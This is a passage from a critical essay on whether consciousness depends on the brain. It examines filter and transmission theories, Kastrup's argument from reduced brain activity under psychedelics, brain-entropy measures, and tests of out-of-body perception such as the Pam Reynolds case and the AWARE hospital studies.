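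James and Huxley also disagreed about what opens the barrier. James thought the most consciousness comes through when the brain is fully active, and little in deep sleep. Huxley thought more comes through when the brain works less efficiently. People now call both views "the filter theory", but evidence that supports one may count against the other.

### What would outlast the glass?

Broad had already attacked the input-and-output view, which he called the instrumental theory, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). On that view, a brain injury can hide a mind from other people or cut off the information it receives, but it can't otherwise change the mind.

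A man might be unable to remember certain events after a head injury. If the injury has only stopped him from expressing himself, he still remembers the events and is lying when he says he doesn't. But he can't find the memories himself. A defender of the theory might answer that the injury works like a blindfold, leaving the power of memory intact but putting some events out of reach. Broad replied that, in that case, the mind has only very general powers, and the body determines every particular use of them.

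Broad's example of a kind man who turns violent raises the same difficulty. If his mind is still kind, we can't know anyone's real character. Broad remarked that lifelong philanthropists might be full of malice that some kink in the brain forces them to express by giving money away.

James's theory avoids this objection. For him, the mind we know is like light that has already passed through the glass, so an injury to the brain changes the mind itself. Augustine overlooks this difference when he calls the view that the soul depends on the brain only for input and output "the transmissive hypothesis" and quotes Churchland's argument against that view.

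But even if the brain only transmits consciousness, the mind we know may not survive the brain's death. Augustine quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who pointed out that when someone breaks a coloured window, the light continues but the particular red or blue that the window made does not. If a person's memories and character are like that colour, they disappear when the brain dies.

Comparing the brain to a television set leads to the same problem. Broadcasts continue after one set breaks, and some people infer that the mind could continue after the brain dies. Gennaro and Fishman point out that damaging a set doesn't affect the signal, whereas damaging a brain alters the patient's experience. Experience is therefore more like the picture on the screen, which changes when the set is faulty and disappears when the set stops working.

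James's critics similarly objected that only an impersonal world-soul could remain after death. He answered that there could be many minds beyond the physical world. Each person's earthly mind might be an extract from a larger self of their own, which keeps a record of what happens on earth, as chequebook stubs record the cheques someone has written. A person could then keep their memories after death.

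This makes personal survival conceivable, but the existence of such records is an extra assumption, which changes in the brain give us no reason to accept. James also described a theory in which consciousness exists before brains do, but in scattered particles that each brain combines into a mind. The mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held this view, thought it ruled out individual immortality. So even if consciousness did not begin with brains, it wouldn't follow that any person survives death.

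Broad's own alternative was the compound theory. Salt is a compound of sodium and chlorine, neither of which has the properties of salt. A mind might likewise be a compound of a living brain and a "psychic factor", neither of which is a mind by itself. The psychic factor might persist after death and carry traces of the person's experiences, but it could not have new experiences on its own.

He thought this theory fitted every ordinary fact about brains and minds, but that the simpler view that the mind depends only on the body fitted them too. He said it would be foolish to accept the compound theory without facts that the simpler view couldn't explain. He thought the only possible facts of this kind came from mediums, and that most of these suggested a persisting trace more than a surviving person. Setting such cases aside, he favoured emergent materialism, the view that mental properties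 arise in sufficiently complex material things.

### Should brain damage improve the mind?

Gennaro and Fishman argue that if the brain limits the mind, damage to the brain should remove some of the limits and improve mental abilities. Strokes and dementia usually impair those abilities.

This is a strong objection to a simple version of Huxley's theory. He could reply that most brain damage breaks the part that receives consciousness, not the valve that restricts it. But he would then have to identify the valve and predict that damaging it brings some gain.

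The objection works less well against James, who thought that an active brain lets more consciousness through. He quoted the Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who held that a simple body lets little consciousness through, while a complex one has more openings. On that view, damage closes openings, so we should expect it to cause losses.

Schiller's idea also partly answers an argument from the complexity of brains. Augustine notes that a chimpanzee and a human can use the same typewriter, and the human doesn't need a more complicated machine to write something more complicated. If the brain were only an instrument, greater mental ability shouldn't require a more complex brain, yet it generally does. A transmission theorist can reply that the brain is more like a lens than a typewriter, because its structure determines what gets through. But this reply leaves less for the consciousness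 behind the brain to contribute as we attribute more of the mind's structure to the brain.

McTaggart suggested that we may need a brain only while we have a body. He compared us to a man shut in a house, who needs clean windows to see the sky but wouldn't need them outside. The comparison shows that something can be essential in one situation and unnecessary in another. But we know that people can see the sky without windows because we have been outdoors, and the comparison gives no similar evidence that we can be conscious without a brain.

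The philosopher Stephen Braude developed McTaggart's idea in 2003 by comparing the mind to a portable electronic device that can run on battery or mains power. Plugging in a laptop can brighten its screen and add functions, but it also makes the laptop less portable and exposes it to power surges. In the same way, a body might both extend and restrict a mind, and expose it to damage it would not otherwise suffer. This would explain why brain damage, like a power surge, does harm instead of freeing the mind.

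Gennaro and Fishman give four replies:

1. Like McTaggart, Braude shows at most that survival is possible, and he leaves no way for evidence about the brain to count against it.
2. Laptops have parts, whereas dualists have traditionally held that the mind has none.
3. We know that a laptop has a second power source. We have no evidence that the mind has one, and Braude doesn't suggest that a laptop can run with no power at all.
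4. Nobody has explained how a damaged mind would get its memories back after death. Saying that God restores them is an assumption made to save the theory.

The third reply seems the strongest. We know about batteries because we have seen laptops work unplugged, but nobody has made an uncontested observation of a mind working without a brain. The second reply affects only dualists who think the mind has no parts, and Braude doesn't need to hold that view. The fourth applies to his own example, because a laptop ruined by a power surge doesn't recover when it is unplugged. A defender could appeal to James's cheque stubs, but would then need evidence that such records exist.

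### Ketamine, doses and receptors

Bergson's version fits the feeling of dissociation well. He compared poisoning the brain to slightly loosening a boat's mooring rope, which is enough to set the boat dancing on the waves. The mind may go on reasoning, but it loses contact with the situation around it, and solid things no longer seem solid. People on ketamine often describe something similar. An OBE might be a more extreme case, in which the brain no longer keeps a person's point of view where their body is.

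As a description this is apt, but to be useful as a theory it should predict something that we wouldn't expect if the brain produces experience. The main versions compare as follows:

| Question | The brain produces experience | James's barrier | Huxley's valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when overall brain activity falls? | Usually less experience | Usually less experience | Sometimes more |
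| What does brain damage do? | Usually removes abilities | Usually removes abilities | Sometimes adds abilities |
| Which receptor must a psychedelic act on? | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Could a drug give someone accurate knowledge that their senses, memory and reasoning couldn't supply? | No | Possibly | Possibly |

The effects of different doses are hard to explain if the brain is a simple valve for consciousness. If a drug opens the valve, more of the drug should open it further. LSD fits this to some extent, since people reported more ego dissolution at 200 µg than at 100 µg. But as people take more ketamine, they go from feeling detached to having vivid dreams while disconnected from their surroundings, and the rat study suggests that still higher doses may end consciousness. Propofol also disrupts the brain, and people usually report no experiences afterwards.

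Huxley would have to add that large doses block reception as well as opening the valve. Physicalists can't work out the right dose from physicalism alone either, but they can point to the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, which is high in ketamine dreams and low under propofol. A follower of James can accept the same measure and say that complex activity lets consciousness through, but would then be borrowing the physicalists' prediction.

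The discovery that LSD's effects depend on the 5-HT2A receptor doesn't favour either theory. Researchers found this by experiment, and nobody could have deduced it from the idea that the brain produces consciousness or that it transmits it. Either theory can explain the finding equally easily, by saying that the receptor alters production or that it alters transmission.

The findings do count against Huxley's claim that mescaline works by depriving the brain of sugar. Ketanserin strongly reduces mescaline's effects, so if the drug causes a sugar shortage without acting through the receptors that ketanserin blocks, the shortage can't be enough to cause the experience. But his followers can give up this claim and still hold that the brain acts as a valve on consciousness, which mescaline opens by stimulating the receptors.

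### What comes through the filter

The theories could differ most in what they predict about the content of OBEs. If the brain constructs OBEs from the senses and memory, they should contain gaps and mistakes that reflect those sources. The Geneva patient saw only her legs and lower trunk from the ceiling, and she had no OBE when her eyes were closed. Another patient always saw himself with combed hair, even when it was a mess. Such limits would be surprising if OBEs freed the mind from its usual restrictions.

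A transmission theorist can reply that the brain distorts whatever comes through it, as James described. But this reply needs some way to recognise distortion. Without one, a defender can credit every accurate detail to the larger mind and blame every mistake on the brain.

Some defenders accept that they need such a test. Footnotes2Plato's *Psychedelic Realism* (2025), a talk by a supporter of the view that psychedelics can reveal something real, discusses people who come to believe during psilocybin or MDMA therapy that a relative abused them as children. The speaker acknowledges that in some cases the abuse seems not to have happened, however real the memory felt, and calls for new criteria to tell the cases apart.

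A filter in the brain also doesn't require a larger mind outside it. The brain normally keeps most of its own signals out of awareness, along with most of what a person could remember. A drug that weakened this selection could flood someone with unusual images, feelings and details from their own senses and memory, which would be enough to explain Huxley's experience of the flowers.

According to Secular Frontier's *Augustine vs Nahm*, Augustine once held a similar view of near-death experiences, supposing that changes in the brain opened the mind to content from the person's own psychology. This account keeps the most attractive part of Huxley's idea, the feeling that a restriction has lifted, and is compatible with the dependence thesis.

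To support Huxley over this account, an experience would have to contain information that could not have come from the person's brain. A feeling of vastness or unity isn't enough, because a brain could produce it even if the person weren't in contact with anything vast. The idealist Bernardo Kastrup instead cites brain scans, arguing that psychedelics seem to enrich experience while reducing brain activity.

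### Can any finding count against it?

Schiller thought it a strength of his theory that no evidence for materialism could affect it. If a man loses consciousness when his brain is injured, we can say that the injury destroyed either the source of his consciousness or the mechanism by which consciousness showed itself. Gennaro and Fishman's first reply to Braude shows that they regard this immunity to evidence as a weakness.

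Schiller's claim can't be true of every version of the transmission theory. James said that the theory gains support from mediums who know things they couldn't have learned by ordinary means. If finding such knowledge would make the theory more probable, then looking carefully and not finding it must make the theory less probable, at least slightly. Likewise, if an accurate report of a hidden object during an OBE would support the theory, repeated failures to see hidden objects count against it.

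Someone can avoid this by saying that the larger mind never gives people any detectable information. Nothing we could observe in a living person would then distinguish transmission from production. This version may still be meaningful, since it implies that something continues after death. But ketamine and psychedelics can't support it, because every drug effect would be the same if the brain produced the mind.

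Augustine points out that two theories can fit the same evidence without being equally probable. A coin that lands heads 20 times in a row could be fair or two-headed, but a two-headed coin is certain to do this, whereas a fair coin does it about once in a million attempts. The transmission theory is like the fair coin only if it leads us to expect other results, such as better memory after some strokes. If its defenders adjust it until it predicts the same results as the production theory, the evidence can't separate the two, and we can choose between them only by comparing their assumptions.

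The adjusted theory assumes a larger consciousness that doesn't help to explain anything we observe. James would object that how the brain could produce consciousness is just as mysterious as how it could transmit it, but the extra assumption would still need justification. Idealists can accept it most easily, because they already believe on other grounds that reality is mental. People without such grounds have little reason to add a mind behind the brain unless someone finds an effect that the brain couldn't produce.

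## Rich experience with reduced brain activity

Kastrup thinks psychedelics create a serious difficulty for physicalism. People who take them report some of the richest experiences of their lives, while brain scans seem to show reduced activity. As an idealist, he holds that a normally working brain is what the narrowing of a wider consciousness looks like from outside. Disrupting the brain could then widen experience, much as in Huxley's version of the filter theory.

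### The argument

Kastrup (2016), in *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, gives the most careful version, which goes roughly like this:

1. If physicalism is true, experience consists entirely of certain brain processes, the neural correlates of consciousness.
2. A richer experience contains more information, because the person can tell more qualities apart and those qualities change more often.
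3. More information requires more metabolism (energy use) in the neural correlates.
4. Psychedelics make experience much richer, but scans show reductions in brain activity and no matching increase anywhere.
5. So the scans count against physicalism.

Kastrup argues that a richer experience must have more active neural correlates, but he doesn't claim that total brain activity must rise. He accepts that many brain processes are unconscious and that some of them inhibit others, so a drug could lower the total while raising the part that makes up experience. Watching fireworks, for example, involves more distinguishable shapes, colours and movements than staring at an overcast night sky. He concludes that the neural correlates of the fireworks must involve more cells, or cells that change state more often.

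Kastrup considers two ways a physicalist might explain the scans. First, the scanner may be too coarse to pick up a rise in the neural correlates of consciousness when nearby unconscious processes fall by more. Kastrup finds it implausible that this would hide every rise. Second, the brain may be computing a "trip" all the time, and the drug may only make it conscious. He doubts that evolution would have favoured this waste of energy. He also points out that researchers can detect the brain activity of a sleeping person who dreams of something as dull as a bronze statue, so the activity behind a psychedelic trip should be easy to see.

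In *Dispelling straw-men*, Kastrup calls the scans "circumstantial evidence" for his own philosophy. He does not say that they refute physicalism, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that later research may change how the results are interpreted.

### What the scanners measure

Researchers use "brain activity" for several different things, and none of the usual methods for scanning people records the firing of individual neurons.

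| Method | What it measures | Why a fall may not mean less firing |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial spin labelling | Blood flow | A drug can narrow the blood vessels |
| BOLD functional MRI | Blood oxygen | The signal depends on blood supply as well as on oxygen use |
| PET with labelled glucose | Sugar use | Each scan averages over many minutes, so brief changes can cancel out |
| MEG and EEG power | Magnetic or electrical rhythms that many neurons share | Neurons may fire as often as before but out of step |

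Power is especially easy to misread because it can fall sharply while the neurons stay just as active. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add one unit to a signal. When they are in step, the total is 10,000 units. When their timing is random, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about √10,000, or 100. Power is the square of the signal's size, so it falls by a factor of about 10,000.

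Psilocybin may produce rich experience while reducing brain activity. The review *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes an MEG study of 15 men in which the drug reduced power from 1 to 50 Hz in association areas at the back of the cortex and from 8 to 100 Hz in those at the front. A model of the recordings linked the loss of a shared rhythm in the posterior cingulate cortex, part of the default mode network, to increased excitability of neurons there.

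### Scans of people on psychedelics

The debate began with a 2012 study of psilocybin, which the research team summarises in *The entropic brain*. Fifteen volunteers received 2 mg into a vein over 60 seconds, partway through an 18-minute scan of blood flow. Flow fell in the thalamus, the putamen and association areas of the cortex, including parts of the default mode network, and did not rise anywhere. The team found similar reductions with BOLD imaging in another 15 people. In Scientific American's *Transcending the Brain*, Kastrup stresses that larger falls went with more intense experiences.

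In 2016 the same group published scans of people given 75 µg of LSD intravenously. Blood flow rose in the visual cortex, but MEG showed widespread reductions in power. The researchers trusted the MEG result more, because LSD might act directly on blood vessels. Kastrup thinks the study confirms the 2012 result. He also cites DMT, but the evidence for that drug comes largely from EEG power, which can fall without neurons firing less.

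*Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* reports that older studies using PET and a related method, SPECT, found, by contrast, that psilocybin and mescaline increased activity in parts of the frontal cortex, the inner temporal lobes and the amygdala. Some of these studies measured glucose use, which is closer to Kastrup's definition of activity as metabolism than blood flow or electrical power is. The review suggests that these results could differ from the MRI results because PET and SPECT average over much longer periods.

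The same review describes people who performed a mental imagery task on ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT. Activity in their primary visual cortex increased. This is the kind of local increase that Kastrup says is missing, and it weakens his comparison with dreams. Dream studies also look for one particular content against a background of sleep, whereas most psychedelic studies compare a changing stream of contents with ordinary wakefulness, when the cortex is already active.

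Newer measurements of blood flow make the 2012 result harder to interpret. In a 2026 thesis, Kristian Larsen reports that psilocybin reduced whole-brain blood flow by 11.7 percent and narrowed the internal carotid artery, which supplies much of the brain, by 10.5 percent. LSD increased whole-brain blood flow by 19.3 percent and did not narrow the artery. Yet Ley and colleagues found no significant difference between the peak effects of comparable doses of the two drugs. If similar experiences can occur whether whole-brain blood flow falls or rises, it is a poor guide to how rich an experience is.

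Narrowed arteries could also explain why people whose blood flow fell more had stronger experiences in the 2012 study. People whose brains received more of the drug's active substance would have had both narrower arteries and stronger experiences, even if the lower blood flow did not cause them.

Results also differ between regions. In the 2023 study *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow*, psilocybin raised relative blood flow in the hippocampus and part of the frontal cortex, and lowered it in parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. Relative flow is a region's share of the total, so it can rise even if the region receives less blood than before. The drug evidently redistributes blood flow as well as reducing it, but this doesn't prove that neurons in the hippocampus worked harder.

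Most recent MRI research has moved away from measuring the amount of brain activity. The 2025 review *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* covers 71 studies, and the largest group, 27, examined functional connectivity, meaning how closely the signals from different regions rise and fall together. In a well-known 2024 study, researchers scanned a few people many times, a method called precision mapping, and found that psilocybin disrupted connectivity across the cortex. Connectivity can change a great deal while the brain uses the same amount of energy.

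### When blood flow and firing come apart

MRI studies usually assume that blood flow follows the firing of neurons in a regular way, a relationship known as neurovascular coupling. Psychedelics may disrupt this relationship, because blood vessels also respond to serotonin.

Adam Bauer, Jonah Padawer-Curry and their colleagues gave mice DOI, a psychedelic that stimulates the 5-HT2A receptor, and recorded neuronal activity and blood signals at the same time. In The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* (2025), Bauer says that neuronal activity increased while the blood signal decreased in some regions, and the reverse happened in others. The coupling between the two changed most in the regions that human psychedelic studies most often highlight, including the default mode network. The team also found possible signs of altered coupling in the human data from the 2024 precision-mapping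 study.

In *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex* (2025), Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues showed moving stripes to awake mice before and after giving them psilocybin. The neurons responded much as before, but the increase in blood flow lasted longer. They then simulated an 80-region brain, keeping neural activity identical and changing only the blood response. Connectivity appeared to increase between nearly all the regions. Another psychedelic, DOI, shortened the blood response, so a correction for one psychedelic may not suit another.

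Not all of these errors favour physicalism. In the rat study *Neurovascular and neuroimaging effects of the hallucinogenic serotonin receptor agonist psilocin*, psilocin made the blood response to whisker stimulation larger at some frequencies while the neurons responded less, so a blood-based scan would have overestimated the neurons' response. By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *Scientists pinpoint cellular mechanism behind psilocin's effects on brain activity*, describes work suggesting that psilocin directly excites some neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex. Animal studies therefore can't establish that neurons in the human brain fire more on psychedelics, but they show that a fall in blood flow is weak evidence that neurons fire less.

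Even in sober people, a brain region can show a weaker BOLD signal while using more energy. In *Task-evoked deactivations*, glucose use in the posterior cingulate cortex increased while people performed a demanding card-sorting task, although the BOLD signal there stayed the same or fell. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) report a similar mismatch for oxygen in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*.

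### Entropy and signal diversity

Many neuroscientists think that psychedelics make brain activity more varied instead of greater. They measure variety in several ways, most of which start from Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of finding the signal in state x, and the sum covers all possible states. Another measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, comes from file compression. In one version, a program reads a sequence from left to right and cuts it whenever the current piece has not occurred earlier, so repetitive sequences need few cuts.

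Suppose we record a signal eight times, writing 1 when it is high and 0 when it is low:

| Readings | Shannon entropy | Lempel–Ziv pieces | Changes of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | 0 bits | 2 (0, 0000000) | 0 |
| 01010101 | 1 bit | 3 (0, 1, 010101) | 7 |
| 01101001 | 1 bit | 5 (0, 1, 10, 100, 1) | 5 |

The alternating and irregular sequences both contain four 1s and four 0s, so both have a Shannon entropy of −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. The irregular sequence has higher Lempel–Ziv complexity because it is harder to predict, yet it has no more 1s and switches between 0 and 1 less often. A signal can therefore become more varied without becoming stronger or switching more often.

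Michael Schartner, Anil Seth and colleagues applied a Lempel–Ziv measure to MEG recordings and found that the signals were more diverse on LSD, psilocybin and ketamine than on placebo. Earlier studies with the same kind of measure had found lower diversity during dreamless sleep and anaesthesia.

### The exchange in *Scientific American*

In *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research* (Scientific American, 2018), Kastrup and University of Virginia researcher Edward Kelly argued that physicalist assumptions were shaping how scientists and journalists interpreted the evidence. For example, they said the press had reported an increase in brain activity when the study had measured how much activity varied. They also called the increases in diversity "tiny" and said that "a formidable chasm still yawns" between the experiences and the changes in the brain.

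Seth, Schartner, Robin Carhart-Harris and three other neuroscientists replied in Scientific American's *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness* that a fall in brain activity was not a reliable finding, since the LSD study had found only modest increases in blood flow. Kastrup answered in *The fix is worse than the problem* (2018) that they had left out the MEG results from the same study. He was right that the omission was misleading, especially as three of the six had worked on that study. But he called MEG power a direct measure of activity and concluded from its fall that activity had fallen, which doesn't follow because MEG power can also fall when neurons are only less synchronised.

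The two sides also disagreed about the size of the increase in diversity. Kelly (2018), in *Further Response to the Psychedelic Neuroimaging Researchers*, put the average increase at about 0.005, on scores between 0.98 and 0.99, and noted that a few participants' scores went down. The neuroscientists considered effect size, the difference relative to the normal spread of scores, more important. If scores usually vary by 0.005, for instance, an increase of 0.005 is large. Kelly thought that the very large number of two-second recordings made the results look impressive. That is a reasonable worry about statistical significance, but effect size doesn't automatically grow with the amount of data.

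In *What psychedelic research can, and cannot, tell us about consciousness* (2018), a post on his blog NeuroBanter, Seth added that we can't meaningfully compare the size of a change in experience with the size of a change in a brain measure. This seems correct, because the two have no common unit and a small change in the right place can have large consequences, as adding the word "not" to a contract can.

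The neuroscientists' claim that their study was "entirely irrelevant" to whether materialism is true is less convincing. Kastrup objected that they could not claim to be explaining experience by brain states and also say that their results had no bearing on the question. Brain research can bear on it in principle, because physicalism would be false if someone's experience changed enormously while nothing at all changed in their brain. Seth's position in his blog post is easier to defend. He says that such studies fit materialism, but can count only against views on which experience and the brain are unrelated, which idealists like Kastrup don't hold.

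### The "TV static" objection

Kastrup argues in *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness* that entropy measures capture only noise, like the static on an untuned television. Psychedelic experiences are often structured and meaningful, so he thinks more noise can't explain them.

He is right that a high score doesn't guarantee structure, because a random sequence scores very high on Lempel–Ziv complexity. But structured signals can score high too. A film, for example, is much harder to compress than a blank screen. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show whether a signal has become more structured or more random.

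The psychopharmacologist David Nutt, replying to Kastrup, agrees that complexity probably doesn't explain the experiences directly. He thinks the complexity and the experiences both result from a disturbance in how the cortex processes information. When the usual control weakens, the visual system might expose the simple shapes and colours from which it normally builds a scene, and emotional centres deeper in the brain might become more active. This is a plausible sketch, but it would make the increase in entropy only a sign of the disturbance.

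The entropy findings are also less consistent than the theory suggests. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* (McCulloch, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 measures from 13 earlier studies on 121 scans of 28 people, taken before and after psilocybin. Five measures rose consistently with the drug's effects, one did so inconsistently, and eight showed no consistent relationship. Some pairs of measures moved in opposite directions, so "brain entropy" is not one quantity. The measure from the 2024 precision-mapping study, which captures how evenly the signal's variation is spread over different spatial patterns, gave consistent results under every method the researchers used to clean the data.

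Even a measure that reliably rises may not track the experience. McCulloch and colleagues mention a study in which Lempel–Ziv complexity rose even though people felt no drug effect. Larsen's thesis compares psychedelics with the stimulants MDMA and amphetamine in 79 people. Psychedelics increased entropy or complexity more on three of six measures, and the other three did not distinguish the two kinds of drug.

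The best answer to the comparison with static comes from *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* (2026), by Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues, including Seth and Carhart-Harris. The researchers scanned 62 people who had never taken a psychedelic, once without psilocybin and once on it, while they rested, meditated, listened to music and watched a film. A machine-learning method turned each person's scans into a path through a simplified space, and a second algorithm used each point on the path to predict what the person was doing.

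On psilocybin, the algorithm was more accurate for people who had stronger mystical experiences (a correlation of 0.64). Random noise would not have been easier to sort by activity in people with stronger experiences. One participant who felt nothing until after the scan had a path like the one without the drug. A simpler measure of how separate the brain's networks were did not predict the experience, so the choice of analysis matters. The blood signal may still distort the details, but a change in the blood vessels alone would not easily explain why the pattern matched both the activity and the person's experience.

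### Where the argument fails

The weakest step is the inference from more information to more metabolism. Information depends on how many states a system can take and how it moves between them, not on how much energy it uses. In the example above, the irregular sequence is the most varied but changes state less often than the alternating one. Similarly, a fixed number of neurons firing at a fixed average rate can form many different patterns or repeat a few.

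Kastrup could respond that his argument only requires that a richer experience involve a greater variety of brain states. That claim is more plausible, but scans don't contradict it. Several measures of variety increase on psychedelics, though researchers disagree about which of them matter.

Removing a process can also make experience more intense. Novella (2012) points out in *Kastrup Responds* that the frontal lobes can be very active in keeping emotions calm, and damage to them can make emotions stronger. He also says the brain has to work to make people feel located inside their bodies, so interrupting that work can produce an out-of-body experience. This helps explain other cases that Kastrup cites, such as a study of more than 100 Vietnam veterans in which damage to the frontal and parietal lobes made mystical experiences more likely. A person who loses the usual sense of where the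 self ends may feel vast without taking in more information.

The claim that psychedelics make experience richer is also ambiguous. In the 2016 paper, richness means information, but part of Kastrup's evidence is that 67 percent of participants in one psilocybin study rated the experience among the five most spiritually significant of their lives. Many trips are full of detail, but ratings of spiritual significance don't measure how detailed an experience is. One DMT user remembered no sights or sensations from part of the trip, yet such moments can seem profound.

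The claim that no increase occurs anywhere is not true of psychedelics in general. LSD can increase blood flow, ayahuasca increased activity in the visual cortex during imagery, and early PET studies found increases in the frontal cortex. These findings are hard to interpret, but so are the reductions that Kastrup relies on.

This doesn't settle the question in favor of physicalism, because nobody has identified a brain measure that reliably matches the richness of experience. Kastrup is right to ask for one, and to object when researchers propose a new measure each time an old one fails. But the lack of an agreed measure is no evidence that experience exceeds what brain activity can produce.

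## Claims of accurate perception and of experience without a working brain

Everyone scanned in the psychedelic studies had a working brain, so those scans can't show what happens without one. Two other kinds of finding would be much more direct evidence against the dependence thesis.

Two kinds of case would be counterexamples to the thesis that consciousness depends on the brain, and one well-established case of either kind would be enough. The first is a person gaining knowledge from the out-of-body viewpoint that they could not have got from their senses, their memory or a lucky guess. For example, if a patient correctly described a picture visible only from the ceiling, it would seem that something had perceived it from there while the patient's eyes and brain were in the bed. The second is an experience reliably dated to a time when the person's brain was not working.

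Accurate perception during an OBE is harder to interpret than an experience whose timing is well established. Metzinger points out that an OBE could be a hallucination and still carry accurate information. For example, someone asleep may dream of a church bell because a real alarm clock is ringing. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Out-of-Body Experience (OBE)*, some parapsychologists think that the mind constructs the view from the ceiling and picks up accurate details by clairvoyance. Clairvoyance would overturn the usual account of how people get information, but it might still require a working brain. A correct description of a hidden picture would therefore be strong evidence against the ordinary account of OBEs, but somewhat weaker evidence that a mind had left its brain.

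### Early laboratory tests

In several surveys, between 10 and 40 percent of people who had experienced OBEs said they saw something during one that they later found to be accurate. The researchers did not check these claims. A better method is to hide a target that the person could see only from outside the body.

In 1968 the psychologist Charles Tart tested whether a young woman he called Miss Z could perceive accurately during an out-of-body experience. She slept in his laboratory for four nights while a machine recorded her brain waves. Each night Tart put a random five-digit number on a shelf that she couldn't reach. On the last night she said that she had left her body and read the number, and she got all five digits right.

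A single guess had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, so luck is a poor explanation. But the shelf was in the same room as Miss Z, and a reflection or a glimpse would have been enough to reveal the number. Putting the number in a locked room next door would have ruled out both. The result would be much stronger evidence if other laboratories had repeated it under tighter conditions, but Psi Encyclopedia, which is sympathetic to such research, describes the laboratory work as scant.

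Other researchers looked for signs that something was present where the person claimed to be. When Stuart Keith Harary reported OBEs, a variety of physical detectors registered nothing. A kitten's movements and meows changed during some of his "visits", but the overall result was not statistically significant. In 1980 Karlis Osis and Donna McCormick tested the psychic Alex Tanous with pictures that he could see only from close up, through a small window. Vibration sensors near the window responded more when he described the picture correctly than when he didn't. This comparison doesn't show whether he did better than guessing, which is the more important question.

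### Pam Reynolds

The best-known case is that of Pam Reynolds, who had surgery in 1991 to remove an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, near her brain stem. To operate safely, surgeons cooled her body and stopped her circulation, a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. For part of the operation she had no heartbeat, blood flow or measurable brain activity.

Afterwards she said that she had left her body and watched the operation. She described a tool like an electric toothbrush with interchangeable blades, which resembles the saw the surgeons used on her skull. She also recalled a woman's voice saying that her blood vessels were too small, and the cardiac surgeon, a woman, had said something like this.

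Mike Hall, in *Pam Reynolds, and putting ‘out-of-body experiences’ to the scientific test*, sets these details against the order of events:

1. Staff anaesthetised Reynolds, taped her eyes shut and fitted earphones that played clicks, so that they could monitor her brain's responses.
2. The surgeons opened her skull with the saw. While preparing to connect her to the bypass machine, the cardiac surgeon found the vessels on one side too small and switched to the other.
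3. The team cooled her to 15 °C and stopped her circulation.
4. They repaired the aneurysm, then warmed her and restarted her heart.

Both verifiable details come from the second step, when her blood was still flowing and she was anaesthetised but not clinically dead.

Hall thinks that she heard the saw and the remark, and that her brain turned the sounds into a scene. He estimates that patients are aware of something during roughly one operation in 2,000. The clicks came about ten times a second, which left gaps for other sounds. A saw of that kind sounds like a dental drill or an electric toothbrush. If he is right, her experience illustrates Metzinger's point, because the viewpoint was a hallucination but some of its contents were accurate.

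Defenders of the case reply that Reynolds's earphones fitted closely and that her anaesthesia was deep. Awareness under those conditions would indeed be unusual. But surgeons perform an enormous number of operations, and we would expect to hear about the few, like hers, in which a patient later described the room well.

Hall also repeats the anaesthetist Gerald Woerlee's argument that a disembodied mind could not have heard anything because it has no eardrums. This is less persuasive, because someone who believes that minds can leave bodies already believes that they can perceive without sense organs, although it is fair to ask how.

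Reynolds also described seeing a light and meeting dead relatives. Her defenders place this part during the circulatory arrest because it seemed to her to come later, but nothing that happened in the operating room can confirm or refute that timing.

### Hidden images in hospitals

Hospital studies are a fairer test because researchers can choose the target beforehand and interview every survivor who agrees, including those with nothing remarkable to tell. Most of these studies have involved cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. Some survivors report a near-death experience (NDE), a vivid episode that often includes a sense of leaving the body, a feeling of peace and a bright light.

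The resuscitation researcher Sam Parnia led the first large study, *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (2014). Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* describes how the team put up 50 to 100 high shelves in each of 15 hospitals in Britain, the United States and Austria, each holding a picture that faced the ceiling. The hospitals recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests, and 330 patients survived. About 140 of them were well enough for an interview and agreed to one.

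Fifty-five of them remembered something from when they were unconscious. Forty-six remembered things that did not resemble an NDE, such as fear or animals, and seven had an NDE without any awareness of the room. Only two described an NDE in which they also saw and heard the staff at work.

Neither of those two patients was in a room with a shelf, and 78 percent of the arrests happened in rooms without one. So nobody in the study who seemed to look down from the ceiling had a picture to look at. Hall overstates the case in treating the lack of a correct description "across thousands of cardiac arrests" as good evidence against a literal reading of OBEs, because most of the patients died and the test never took place.

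One of the two patients was too ill for further interviews. The other, a 57-year-old man, said he had watched from a corner of the room while a nurse and a bald, heavily built man in blue worked on his body. He also remembered an automated voice telling staff to shock him. Medical records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with such a voice, and the researchers calculated that he might have been aware for up to three minutes after his heart stopped.

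This is the strongest case from the study, but its timing is more impressive than its details. He could have heard the voice through ordinary hearing. He met the man in blue the next day and recognised him, so the meeting may have created or sharpened his memory of the man's appearance. He had been talking to the nurse just before he lost consciousness.

The Vienna hospital in the AWARE study continued the research for seven more years. Sterz, Berger and colleagues (2023) report in *Lapses of the Heart* that they replaced the fixed pictures with a laptop above one emergency bed. The laptop faced the ceiling and switched at random among 29 images. The main interviewer didn't know what the images were, and the computer logged every attempt to read its record of the images shown.

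In 126 interviews, only one patient, a 79-year-old woman, seemed to refer to the screen. She had seen a field of pink flowers like water lilies and thought the staff had displayed it for her. When the researchers read the log after the study ended, they found that the images shown above her bed looked nothing like flowers. They were wrong to write that this result vindicated the view that consciousness depends solely on the brain, because she said she saw the flowers while waking up and did not claim to have looked down at anything.

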